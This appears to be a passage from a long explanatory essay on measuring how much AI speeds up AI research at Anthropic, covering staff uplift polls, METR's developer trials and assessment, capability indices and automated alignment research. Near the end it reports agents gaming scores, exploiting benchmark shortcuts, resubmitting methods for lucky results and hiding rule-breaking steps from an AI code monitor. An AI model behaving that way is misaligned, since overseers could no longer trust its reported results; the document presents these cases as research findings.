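The questions about time and about the fraction of value should have given nearly the same uplift, but they didn't. METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them and is confident that both overstated the gain.

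METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. They knew about METR's earlier research on people who overestimate how much AI helps, which may have made them more realistic or may have led them to overcorrect. The sample was also not representative, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded and other participants came from its staff's professional networks.

Even so, this survey is a better guide than Anthropic's poll to what a company should ask. METR recommends defining the quantity carefully, as value rather than speed, and asking managers or productivity researchers, who have more practice judging what a team's output is worth. Offering a choice of ranges might also help. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, an earlier staff questionnaire, did this with options such as getting 20–40% more done in the same time. Most people can probably choose a range more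 reliably than they can decide between multipliers of three and five.

Estimating time from records instead of memory doesn't remove the problem. In February 2026, METR published an analysis of transcripts from seven of its technical staff working with Claude Code. AI appeared to make the assisted tasks between 1.5 and 13 times faster. The author regards these factors as a soft upper limit on the real gain, because people use an agent where it helps most, and a task done ten times faster may not be worth ten times as much.

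### METR's trials

The best-known reason to distrust self-reports is a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025, with models that companies have since replaced several times. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* (2025) explains the design. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks, most of them an hour or two long, from open-source projects they knew well. They estimated how long each task would take with and without AI, and METR then randomly decided whether the developer could use AI on it.

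Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterward they still believed it had cut the time by 20%. Outside experts had also predicted cuts, of 39% among economists and 38% among machine-learning specialists, according to the paper's abstract, which Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reprints.

METR checked many other explanations. The slowdown didn't fade as the novelty wore off, as it should have if developers had been working extra hard on the tasks without AI to prove a point. Unfinished tasks are also an unlikely explanation, because there were only 13, split about evenly between the two conditions. The slowdown was probably real for these developers and tools, but the sample was small, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39%.

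This result is obsolete as a measure of what AI can do now, but it is still useful as evidence about self-reports. The developers thought they were working about 1.25 times as fast as usual but were working at 0.84 times their usual speed, so they overestimated by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff were wrong by the same factor, their fourfold uplift would really be about 2.7. But there is no particular reason to expect the same factor at Anthropic. Kwa thinks the developers' inexperience with AI tools explains part of the slowdown, and that explanation doesn't apply to Anthropic's staff.

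METR tried again in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, and reported the results in February 2026. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones. Both confidence intervals included zero, ranging from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

METR considers even these results unreliable, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join the study. Of those who did join, between 30% and 50% told METR that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made these problems worse. In addition, developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to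 say how long any one task had taken.

A trial can miss most of the time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI cuts seven of them to nine hours each and the other three to one hour each, so all ten take 66 hours instead of 100, a saving of 34%. If he keeps those three out of the trial, METR measures 63 hours instead of 70, a saving of 10%.

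It is uncertain how much this mattered in practice. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) estimates a 6% speed-up for the whole sample, or about 20% with values deliberately chosen to favour a large effect. METR believes AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026 than its first trial had found, but calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the change.

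Developers who refuse to give up AI for $50 an hour evidently value it highly, though perhaps for comfort as well as output. METR has considered shorter and better-paid experiments, fixed tasks, and assigning some developers to do all their tasks without AI, rather than assigning task by task. The last option would stop developers from picking their tasks, but the keenest users of AI would be even less likely to volunteer.

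The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, weighed such conflicting evidence when it estimated the current speed-up in coding. Its forecaster treated the 1.04 figure from METR's second trial as something like a lower bound, considered it alongside other evidence, including the fourfold result from Anthropic's survey, and settled on a twofold speed-up.

### What a true fourfold uplift would look like

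Greenblatt asked what else would have to be true if the poll result were right. He reads "four times more productive" strictly, to mean that Anthropic would be just as happy to have no AI if each of its staff could instead do four hours' work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. He calls this serial labour acceleration. It is worth much more than having four times as many employees, and more than doing this week's particular tasks four times faster.

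Greenblatt's formula implies that if staff worked four times faster, research would go about 2.15 times faster with the same computing power. He attributes two thirds of AI progress to research and the rest to larger training runs, so overall progress would be about 1.75 times faster. Outsiders should be able to notice a change of that size. Greenblatt wrote that if he came to believe it was happening, he would move his median date for an AI that can automate coding from four years away to about 1.3 years away.

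He didn't believe it. His low-confidence guess was a speed-up of about 1.55, and he thought well-informed Anthropic employees were closer to 1.5 than to 4. By his formula, a speed-up of 1.55 makes overall progress only about 1.2 times faster, which would be hard to see amid the ordinary variation in model releases. However, the strength of his argument depends on the exponents. If the staff's exponent is 0.3 instead of 0.55, even a true fourfold uplift speeds up progress by only a third, which would be much easier to miss.

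Anthropic had already replied in the system card for Mythos Preview, the document that accompanied the model. It estimated that doubling its overall rate of progress would take about a fortyfold uplift, roughly ten times what it had observed. Greenblatt thinks 5.3-fold would be enough, and he reads the AI Futures Project's model as requiring about eightfold. Anthropic had not published the reasoning behind its much higher figure. The explanation may simply be that an answer of "four" in a quick poll doesn't mean a fourfold uplift in Greenblatt's sense.

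Kwa's calculation could reconcile the numbers. His researchers would have needed 4.5 weeks without AI to do what they now do in one, so they could honestly have answered "four" if they were thinking of this week's tasks, even though the value of their research had risen only 2.8 times. Anthropic's wording was meant to prevent that reading, but people answering quickly may well have read it that way.

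Some of the consequences Greenblatt described have since appeared. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had a year earlier. This makes a large uplift in the autumn more plausible, but it doesn't confirm the March poll, because staff were using stronger models by autumn and AI's help may not explain the whole change. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in response to METR's findings that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say exactly how much.

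### Counts that are harder to inflate

No single number is likely to show how much more research gets done. Rush, who also worked on METR's 2025 trial, told Davison in *Does AI really make coding faster?* that time saved is only one aspect of productivity and that a collection of metrics would be more informative. Lines of code and OpenAI's count of experiments per researcher are poor measures because AI makes it easy to write more code and run more experiments. A better measure would track something that is still scarce when people use AI.

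One possible measure is the time from idea to result. The clock starts when someone first writes an idea down and stops when the team has a result it trusts enough to act on. Suppose this used to take ten working days: two for coding, five for waiting and running the experiment, and three for analysis and discussion. If AI makes the coding eight times faster, the total falls to 8.25 days, and the team is about 1.2 times faster. Writing more code or running more experiments improves the figure only if it helps the team reach a conclusion sooner.

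Teams could still make themselves look faster by choosing easier ideas or by writing ideas down late. More computing power would also shorten the measured time without AI's help, so the company should record time spent waiting for machines separately. It should report the slowest projects along with the median, because many quick, minor tests would lower the median even if important work took as long as before.

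Another possible measure is the number of experiments that change a decision, such as whether to drop a method or use it in the next large training run. If a team goes from ten experiments a month to fifty, and the number that change a decision goes from four to six, it is running five times as many experiments but getting only 50% more useful findings. This count would also rise if AI helped the team choose better experiments, even if the team ran no more of them.

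This measure depends on people judging what counts, and almost any experiment can be said afterwards to have influenced something. To guard against this, a team could write down beforehand what it will do if the experiment doesn't run and what it would do after each possible result. A few months later, someone outside the team could check a random sample of experiments to see whether the decisions changed and whether anyone had since reversed them. Large decisions should count for more than small ones, or teams could raise their score by splitting one decision into several.

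## How fast the models are improving

The third step of the argument, that more research leads to faster progress, needs its own measurement. If the easy discoveries are gone, a company may have to double its useful experiments every year just to keep improving its models at the same pace. To see whether the pace has changed, it has to compare this year's models with those of two or three years ago.

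### How a capability index works

Leading models soon get nearly everything right on most benchmarks, which can then no longer separate a good model from a better one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) statistically combines many benchmarks into a capability index, which places models on one scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks.

The underlying idea is that a model's chance of answering a question depends on the gap between its ability and the question's difficulty:

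chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. If a is 1, a model succeeds half the time when its ability equals the difficulty, 73% of the time when its ability is one unit higher, and 88% of the time when it is two units higher. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results at once.

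Overlapping tests make it possible to place models on one scale. If an old model took tests A and B, and a new one took B and C, their scores on B show how far apart the models are, and the new model's score on C shows how hard C is. Together, these give an estimate of how the old model would score on C, which it never took.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has an arbitrary zero point and unit size. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on it and GPT-5 scores 150. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, a review of the evidence from the spring of 2026, says the ECI combines 37 benchmarks. Anthropic has its own version, the AECI. Todd couldn't get a clear account of how the two differ, but his best guess was that the AECI contains more coding and agent tasks, while mathematics has more influence at the top end of the ECI.

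Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models do better at software and worse at mathematics than their overall scores would suggest. An index full of coding tasks would therefore overstate Claude's overall ability. But the software advantage has been fairly consistent across generations, so it should raise all of Claude's scores by a similar amount and have little effect on the measured rate of improvement.

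### Reading acceleration from the slope

Suppose the score of a company's best model rises by 15 points a year for several years, then by 30 points the next year. The slope has doubled, so the acceleration is 2. The units don't affect this ratio, because if every point became two, the slopes would be 30 and 60. Todd heard that Anthropic had anchored its scale to the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which made its scores too high. If so, comparing AECI scores with ECI scores would be misleading, but the ratio of two AECI slopes would be unaffected.

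Points don't measure real-world effect, however, so a 30-point gain isn't necessarily twice as useful as a 15-point gain. Suppose the value of a model's work doubles with every 15 points. A steady gain of 15 points a year would then double the value every year, and 30 points a year would quadruple it. But if customers are waiting for an ability that the model still lacks after gaining 30 points, the gain might add almost no value. Whether progress is accelerating can also depend on the scale, since in the first example the index rises in a straight line while the value grows by more each year.

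### An acceleration that AI researchers didn't cause

Progress had already sped up once, before AI was doing much of the research. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score grew 90% faster after April 2024 than in the two years before. At that time, Claude was writing only a few percent of Anthropic's code.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) looked more closely at four measures: the ECI, an index of mathematics tests, METR's time horizon (the length, in human working time, of tasks that a model completes half the time) and the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML V2. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a fixed date. It then checked how well each curve predicted the results of later models, mainly over the following six months.

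Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times faster than ordinary models. At about the same time, companies began using much more reinforcement learning and more computing power for each answer, so the data can't separate these causes. Several other accelerating curves also fit the data well, and Epoch AI doesn't think the exact rate of growth can be determined.

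Of the four measures, only WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code, with no outside tools, and companies haven't aimed their recent training at conditions like these. The other three measures consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works well because a computer can check the answer. So progress may have sped up mainly on the tasks that are easiest to train for. This is weak evidence, though, because WeirdML V2 has only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

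A company that releases small improvements more often can wrongly appear to be progressing faster. Epoch AI also checked for this by repeating its analysis with scores filled in for the days between releases, and its main conclusions held.

This earlier speed-up is the best reason not to treat acceleration as proof that AI is driving the research. Models began improving faster when people found a better way to train them.

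### A jump or a steeper line?

The next sign of acceleration came in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. Todd calculated that it represented about six months of progress on Anthropic's index in only two months. He saw four possible explanations. First, Mythos might be a fluke, or Anthropic might be catching up with its competitors. Second, Anthropic might have used an unusually large amount of training compute, which would fit the model's price to customers, about five times that of its predecessor. Third, AI might have been picking up general skills that help with agent tasks of every length. Fourth, AI might have made Anthropic's researchers so productive that they were progressing three times as fast. Todd found the first two most plausible, partly because he didn't believe AI was helping researchers enough to explain such a large speedup.

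Results from one model can't distinguish a one-time jump from a lasting acceleration, because a jump temporarily raises the measured rate of improvement. Suppose a company that gains 15 points a year makes a single 10-point jump and then returns to its old pace. It gains 25 points in the first year, so it appears to be improving 1.7 times as fast as before. After two years it has gained 40 points, or 20 a year, which is only 1.3 times the old pace.

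The measured acceleration also depends on whose models are included. Outside estimates put Mythos roughly on trend among the best models from all developers, although those estimates were converted from Anthropic's scores. If part of one company's acceleration comes from catching up with competitors, the acceleration will shrink when the trend line includes every developer's models. For example, a company that starts 10 points behind the leader and catches up in a year gains 25 points if the leader gains 15. The company's own trend line gets much steeper, even though the best model in the world improves no faster than before.

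Todd said to watch whether the next one or two big releases were also above the trend. Anthropic could check this sooner than anyone else because it had its next models before releasing them.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster and how much of any change was due to AI. This was a high-access assessment, in which an outside body sees confidential data and interviews staff. On 5 November, METR published the assessment as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), along with a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

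Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for its internal models, with sample tasks and answers, and figures for training compute and past efficiency gains. METR also saw headcounts, code counts, spending on agents, staff surveys, and documents on research that AI had done by itself. It interviewed about 15 key employees on topics that were fixed in advance and excluded the most sensitive ones. In a few cases Anthropic held back relevant information. Two Anthropic researchers worked closely with METR throughout, collecting data and doing some of the analysis. They probably knew more about the subject than anyone else, but METR was relying on the company's own people for part of its work.

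Before the assessment, METR thought a marked acceleration would be surprising. Discoveries get harder to make, and progress depends heavily on growth in computing power, so doubling the pace would take remarkable growth in other inputs. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, whose newsletter thezvi quotes much of the assessment.

Since October 2025, the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025.

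The interval doesn't cover every source of uncertainty. According to Thomas in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*, the estimate varies more widely under the other methods that METR tried. An analyst has to choose which models to include, where the old trend ends and how to draw the two lines, and a year provides few new models for testing those choices.

METR's overall judgement is therefore less precise than its measurement. Most of the staff on the project think that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but they wouldn't be surprised if the multiple were 1.3 or 3. A year would now bring about sixteen months of progress at the old rate if the multiple were 1.3, and three years if it were 3. An increase of 1.3 times would be hard to notice from outside, but a tripling would upset almost any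 plan for managing the risks.

METR lists reasons why its estimate might be too high or too low. It might be too high because the AECI concentrates on tasks that a computer or another model can grade, and Anthropic's models may not be improving as fast at "messy" work with no clear right answer. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary year look fast by comparison. The estimate might be too low because some growth rates had risen again recently, and because the AECI has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

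### What the unreleased models add

The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model that Anthropic had released, gave an acceleration of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. The Indian Express reports that three of these, which the assessment calls Models 2, 3 and 4, finished training in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively.

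The change from 1.7 to 1.9 is well within the interval. The added internal models matter more for the shape of the line. With public models alone, an outsider could argue that Mythos was a one-off jump and that progress had since returned to its old slope. Mowshowitz thinks the internal models rule this out, because scores kept climbing at the faster pace after the jump. Todd had asked for this check in the spring, and the result favours a real change of slope.

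Delaying the release of models also limits what Epoch AI or anyone else can learn from public data. If a company withholds its best models for several months, a public index will show a change of pace several months late, and the delay will grow if the company becomes more cautious about releases. A company that stopped releasing its best models altogether would appear to have stopped improving them.

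Unreleased models need careful dating, though. If a company dates its old models by their release and its new ones by the end of training, three months before release, a year's worth of progress would seem to take nine months. The chart would falsely show progress accelerating by a factor of 1.33. Using the same event for both periods, either the end of training or release, avoids this error.

### Training compute and compute efficiency

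The first suspect for any speed-up is computing power. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause this one.

Anthropic's training compute has grown, but growth at a constant rate produces improvement at a constant rate. As a rough rule, each tripling of a model's training compute adds about the same number of index points, so a company that triples its compute every year gains that many points every year. For compute alone to speed up improvement, it has to grow by a larger multiple each year than it did before.

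*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes capability as the product of training compute and "compute multipliers", which are improvements in methods that make each unit of compute go further. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) Suppose both factors treble every year, so that the product grows ninefold. To double the pace on a scale like the AECI, the product would have to grow 81-fold (nine times nine) each year. If methods still improved threefold a year, compute would have to grow 27-fold to explain the change alone. A surge like that would be hard to miss in the records that Anthropic gave METR.

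The other possibility in this example is that compute still trebles in a year and methods improve 27-fold. A 27-fold improvement is three treblings instead of one, so methods have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. If methods had supplied two thirds of the earlier progress instead of half, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

Compute efficiency measures this part of progress directly. If a company needed 100 units of training compute to reach 140 points on an index last year and needs 25 this year, its efficiency has risen fourfold. Unlike the slope of the index, this figure doesn't rise just because the company has bought more chips for its largest training run. A fourfold saving is also easier to interpret than a gain of 20 index points.

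This measure also has weaknesses. The saving in computing power depends on the score chosen, and a method that saves a lot on small models may save little on large ones. A company can also train a small model on answers from a large one. The small model then seems to need little computing power, because the total leaves out what went into the large one.

Compute efficiency also doesn't show whether people or AI deserve the credit for a gain. Suppose a fourfold gain came from two changes that each doubled efficiency. A researcher thought of the first, and Claude wrote the code and ran the trials in two days. Without Claude, she might have needed a month or dropped the idea. AI's contribution is how much sooner the improvement arrived, but logs don't show when it would have arrived without AI. Claude suggested the second change, a better data mixture, after reading several hundred failed experiments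 that people had designed. Dividing the credit for that change is close to meaningless. It is easier to estimate how long a company's researchers would have taken to find each change without AI.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

Infobae reports METR's highly uncertain estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. The 80% is a share of the increase in pace, and most of Anthropic's total progress still comes from elsewhere. If the pace has risen from 1 to 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, and without it Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate.

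METR reached its view of AI's role partly by elimination. It had ruled out faster growth in training compute, and its interviews and surveys were consistent with AI having doubled the pace. Employees said that AI was speeding up their research mainly by assisting them, and that its fully autonomous contributions were smaller so far. The weakness of elimination is that it attributes to AI the effects of any cause the investigators overlook or underestimate. According to NewsBreak's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR's researchers were confident about compute but called their view of AI's role a guess.

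Several other causes remain possible. Thomas points out that a company's methods, data and organisation can all change at the same time as its use of AI. Ruling out the growth of training runs also doesn't rule out an increase in the compute used for experiments. And if Anthropic had learned from its competitors' published work or products, its line would rise faster for reasons that have little to do with Claude.

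The timing gives some evidence of how much AI has contributed to the acceleration. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since. This fits the steep rise in code per contributor at Anthropic in the first half of 2026. It also fits METR's survey of technical workers, who estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 a year later. The boost from a one-off improvement in training methods should have faded by now, whereas help from AI has kept growing.

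Still, two things can rise together without one causing the other. Comparing teams within Anthropic would give better evidence. If the teams that adopted AI earliest also sped up earliest and most, it would be much harder to attribute the speedup to a new training method that all the teams shared.

### Twelve times as productive

In October, Anthropic's staff reported a twelvefold uplift from the latest internal model in informal Slack polls, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence because staff put little effort into them and because a gain for one person does not produce an equal gain for the company.

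Cotra is more willing to take the number seriously. She works backwards from METR's doubling. If methods have to improve two to three times as fast, and if researchers' labour and experiment compute matter equally, then researchers must be working four to nine times as fast, the square of that speedup. Since discoveries get harder to find as progress speeds up, she raises this to perhaps ten, which is surprisingly close to twelve.

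The match is less impressive than it looks, because Cotra's figure of ten depends on METR's estimate and on assumptions that, as she acknowledges, could easily halve or double it. Under a different formula, which Greenblatt published at Redwood Research, a twelvefold uplift would make research about 3.9 times as fast and overall progress about three times as fast, which is at the very top of METR's range. In the same formula, an uplift of about 4.2 would be enough to produce the part of a doubling that METR credits to AI. On these assumptions, Anthropic's staff overestimated the uplift about threefold.

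Both calculations make it hard to defend Anthropic's estimate from the spring that doubling its pace would take a fortyfold uplift. Its pace has since about doubled, and even its employees' highest estimates of uplift are less than a third of that. Either AI caused much less of the acceleration than METR believes, or the company's threshold was several times too high. The second seems more likely, since in both outside models the required uplift is tenfold or less.

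So the polls can't show how much AI speeds up Anthropic as a whole, but they may show the direction of change. If the same kinds of people answered the same question twice and the answer doubled, something about their work probably changed, even if neither number was right.

### What Anthropic redacted

Readers can see the 1.9 figure, its interval and METR's conclusions, but not most of the reasons behind them. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and the terms of the assessment allowed Anthropic to redact anything that wasn't already public. Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and to say whether its findings depended on that material, which they did.

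METR quotes Anthropic as saying the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But according to ETV Bharat, he argued that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up would show others how to go faster, and so add to the risks that worry METR. He also called the details commercially sensitive.

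The reason is plausible, because a list of the training methods that produced the largest gains would be valuable to any competitor. It is less clear why outsiders couldn't see more of the evidence in a less detailed form, such as growth rates without the methods behind them, though METR says that some of the redactions are difficult even to describe without revealing sensitive information.

The missing evidence matters most for judging what caused the acceleration. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of it, as Cotra notes, along with the analysis of what might hold back further acceleration. Anthropic also limited how precisely METR could state its estimates of the pace. Outsiders therefore can't check whether 80% follows from the data or whether 40% would fit just as well. They also can't recalculate the acceleration with different models left out, or see whether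 compute efficiency gains sped up when the index did.

More disclosure wouldn't have produced complete agreement, because even METR's and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to fit the redacted evidence together. METR says the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. That judgement deserves some weight, because it comes from people who spent eleven weeks looking and came to believe in an acceleration they hadn't expected. McCandlish said on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace of progress in the coming weeks.

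## AI's part in training its successors

A company's models can improve twice as fast while people still make every important decision about how to train them. Gains compound only if each model helps more than the last in making the next one. The statement "AI helped to train this model" is too vague to show whether that is happening, because it could mean that an agent sped up one routine or that it designed the whole training run.

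### A ladder of involvement

The tasks involved in training a successor can be roughly ranked by how long it takes to discover a mistake and how much the mistake wastes. In the lowest-ranked tasks, a mistake shows up within minutes and wastes little time or computing power. In the highest-ranked, a company may spend months and much of its computing power before it knows whether a choice was right, and it rarely learns what the alternative would have produced.

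| Part of the work | Record that would show AI's part | What a person still does |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning low-level code | Author of each change, with running times before and after | Picks the program and sets the correctness checks |
| Finding faults in a run | Incident log of who raised the alarm, found the cause and made the repair | Decides whether to pause or restart |
| Generating training data and environments | Label for the model that made each item, and whether the item reached the final run | Chooses the skills to train and samples the results |
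| Designing the training recipe | Dated proposals, later edits and trial results | Sets the goal and budget; changes or rejects proposals |
| Choosing research directions | Origin of each project that received computing power | Decides which problems matter |
| Deciding to launch or scale a run | Sign-off form with the options, the recommendation and the choice | Commits the computing power and answers for the result |

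The recipe is the set of choices that define a training run, such as the data mix, the order of the stages and the methods used in each.

AI could take on higher-level work before lower-level work. For example, a company could ask a model whether to launch a training run while its engineers still tune the code by hand. One success shows only that AI can do a kind of work, so a company would need to report how much of each kind AI does routinely.

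### Faster code, repaired runs and training material

Progress is clearest on the most basic tasks. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. The model repeatedly rewrites and times the code, which must pass the same correctness checks as the original. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times.

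Success here can be verified very easily with a clock and a fixed set of checks. But Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends on how much the starting code can be improved. If the code for a real training run wastes a fifth of its time, even a perfect programmer can only make it 1.25 times faster. The comparison between models is more informative, because they all face the same test. A person with another week might go well beyond the human figure of 4 times.

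Claude's two-hour diagnosis of the crashing training jobs is an example of finding faults, and it was easy to verify because crashes are obvious. Faults that don't cause crashes are harder to detect. For example, if an error in the data makes a model slightly worse at one language, staff may not notice until the run is over. In March 2026, Chan and colleagues noted that there was still little data on how well AI can monitor and troubleshoot training runs.

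OpenAI's agents have since taken on much more run monitoring but still very little high-level planning, so most of their work is on the lower part of the ladder. OpenAI's figures don't record which model the work went into, so it's impossible to tell from them how much agents contributed to any particular successor.

AI also makes a lot of training material. An employee at one frontier company, for example, used internal tools to generate about a thousand environments. A company can quickly check that an environment runs and that its task has a solution. To find out whether the environment improves the next model, the company has to train one model with it and one without. It should also record how many of the environments reached the final training run, because the number generated overstates AI's contribution if the team used only a few.

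### Agents that design training methods

Anthropic's *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues (April 2026), tested whether AI agents could design a training method. The experiment used two small open models. The weaker one labelled which of two chat answers was better, and the agents had to train the stronger one from those unreliable labels.

The score was the share of the performance gap that a method recovered. Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would be right 80% of the time if it trained on correct answers. The researchers' own best result from tuning four existing methods was 0.23, which would put the strong model at 64.6% in this example. The agents scored 0.97, which would put it at 79.4%.

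The agents used some methods that people might not have tried. One method kept only the half of the weak model's labels that best fitted the strong model's internal grouping of the examples, and it recovered 0.75 of the gap.

The researchers chose this problem partly because a computer could score the results, but the agents still found shortcuts. In a mathematics version of the task, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often correct, so it could score well without using the weak model. In a coding version, an agent worked out which model had probably written each solution and which of those models tended to be right. The researchers therefore had the agents search for methods on the chat task, where cheating was harder, and used the mathematics and coding tasks only to test whether the methods worked there too.

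The agents' methods carried over unevenly. The best one recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics but only 0.47 in code, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*. The researchers also tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The gain was half a point, which could easily have been noise. This wasn't the agents' best method, since it had recovered 0.78 of the gap in the original experiment, and the researchers suspect that they adapted it poorly. One failed attempt doesn't show that the agents' methods can't work at full size. But a training method has to work at full size to help make a successor, and the agents hadn't yet produced one that did.

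Human researchers supplied the problem, the scoring rules and a different starting direction for each of the nine agents. When they left out the starting directions, the agents converged on a few similar ideas, improved more slowly and ended with a lower score.

### The August 2026 study

A second study was closer to the training of real models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train out ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, agreeing with a user's false belief and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained a small model for about half an hour on one chip and received a score. It could keep trying for up to 48 hours.

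Chen and colleagues made it hard for an agent to score well by cheating or by improving only some of a model's abilities. The agent never saw the test questions, and a separate AI monitor read its code before each run. The score combined three to five benchmarks by multiplying the results and taking a root, so a method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on the third scored zero. The evaluator also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

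Diario TI's *Un estudio de Anthropic explora cómo la IA puede mejorar la seguridad* reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the behaviour. They also helped on a benchmark the agents had never worked on, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, compared with 20% for human researchers.

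The contest was unequal. The 28 human researchers had up to eight hours each to develop an idea but, unlike the agents, couldn't revise it after seeing a score. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, which makes a lucky score more likely. If 150 equally good methods each had a typical random error of 3 points, the top scorer would appear about 8 points better than it was. Luck of that size couldn't explain the difference on deception, but the chance to revise might explain much of it. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

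A fairer test of what people add came from 30 further runs in which an agent began with one researcher's idea and could later abandon it. These runs did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Directions from people did help in the April project, but they helped by keeping the agents on different ideas, and in August more varied ideas weren't associated with better scores. So people's ideas may add little when the target is this well defined.

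The study's most direct evidence about successors is a separate experiment in which Claude Sonnet 5 designed alignment training for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Over about 60 hours, it tried more than 50 solutions and chose one that used about 2,400 training examples. According to Diario TI, this closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit of the ten behaviours. The released version of Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's full process, closed 72%.

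In this experiment, AI designed part of the recipe for a frontier model and nearly matched the company's own. But the company's full process has to handle many more than ten behaviours, so matching it on those ten is easier than doing everything it does. Clubic's *Anthropic montre comment une IA peut désormais améliorer d'autres IA* adds that researchers still have to check whether such fixes survive later reinforcement learning. The experiment did not cover pre-training, which takes much of the computing power and determines much of what a model can do.

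Chen and colleagues also found cheating in 2.4% of the 1,601 agent runs they monitored. Some agents resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance, built training data to resemble the benchmark, or hid a step that broke the rules. The researchers were able to exclude these runs because they had written down in advance what counted as cheating.

Much alignment work offers no such protection. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that many important alignment tasks are fuzzy and hard to supervise, so the results could look convincing but contain errors that both people and agents miss. The company would then train its next model wrongly believing it had solved a problem. The August study is therefore good evidence that AI can design training to reach a measured target, but much weaker evidence that it can design a whole training recipe, because some of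 the worst flaws in a recipe may have no benchmark.

### Choosing what to try

Anthropic tested models' research judgement on a choice with no automatic score, using Claude as the judge. When the researcher had taken a detour, the judge preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time, up from 51% for Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025. So models improved at this within a few months, but when the researcher had chosen well, the judge still preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

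These percentages give a rough idea of when Claude should make the choice instead of the researcher. Suppose every moment in a session is either a detour or a strong move by the researcher. If one moment in ten is a detour, the judge would prefer Claude's suggestion about 24% of the time overall. The judge would prefer Claude's suggestion more than half the time only if over two thirds of the moments were detours.

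Success was also much harder to verify than in the test of training code. The judge had information about how the researcher's choice turned out, but nobody had tried Claude's suggestion, which might also have led to a detour. A judge from the same family of models may also share Claude's blind spots. The choices were also small, such as what to check next when a training run keeps crashing. Deciding which problem a team should spend six months on is a different skill, and a good test of it would take at least six months.

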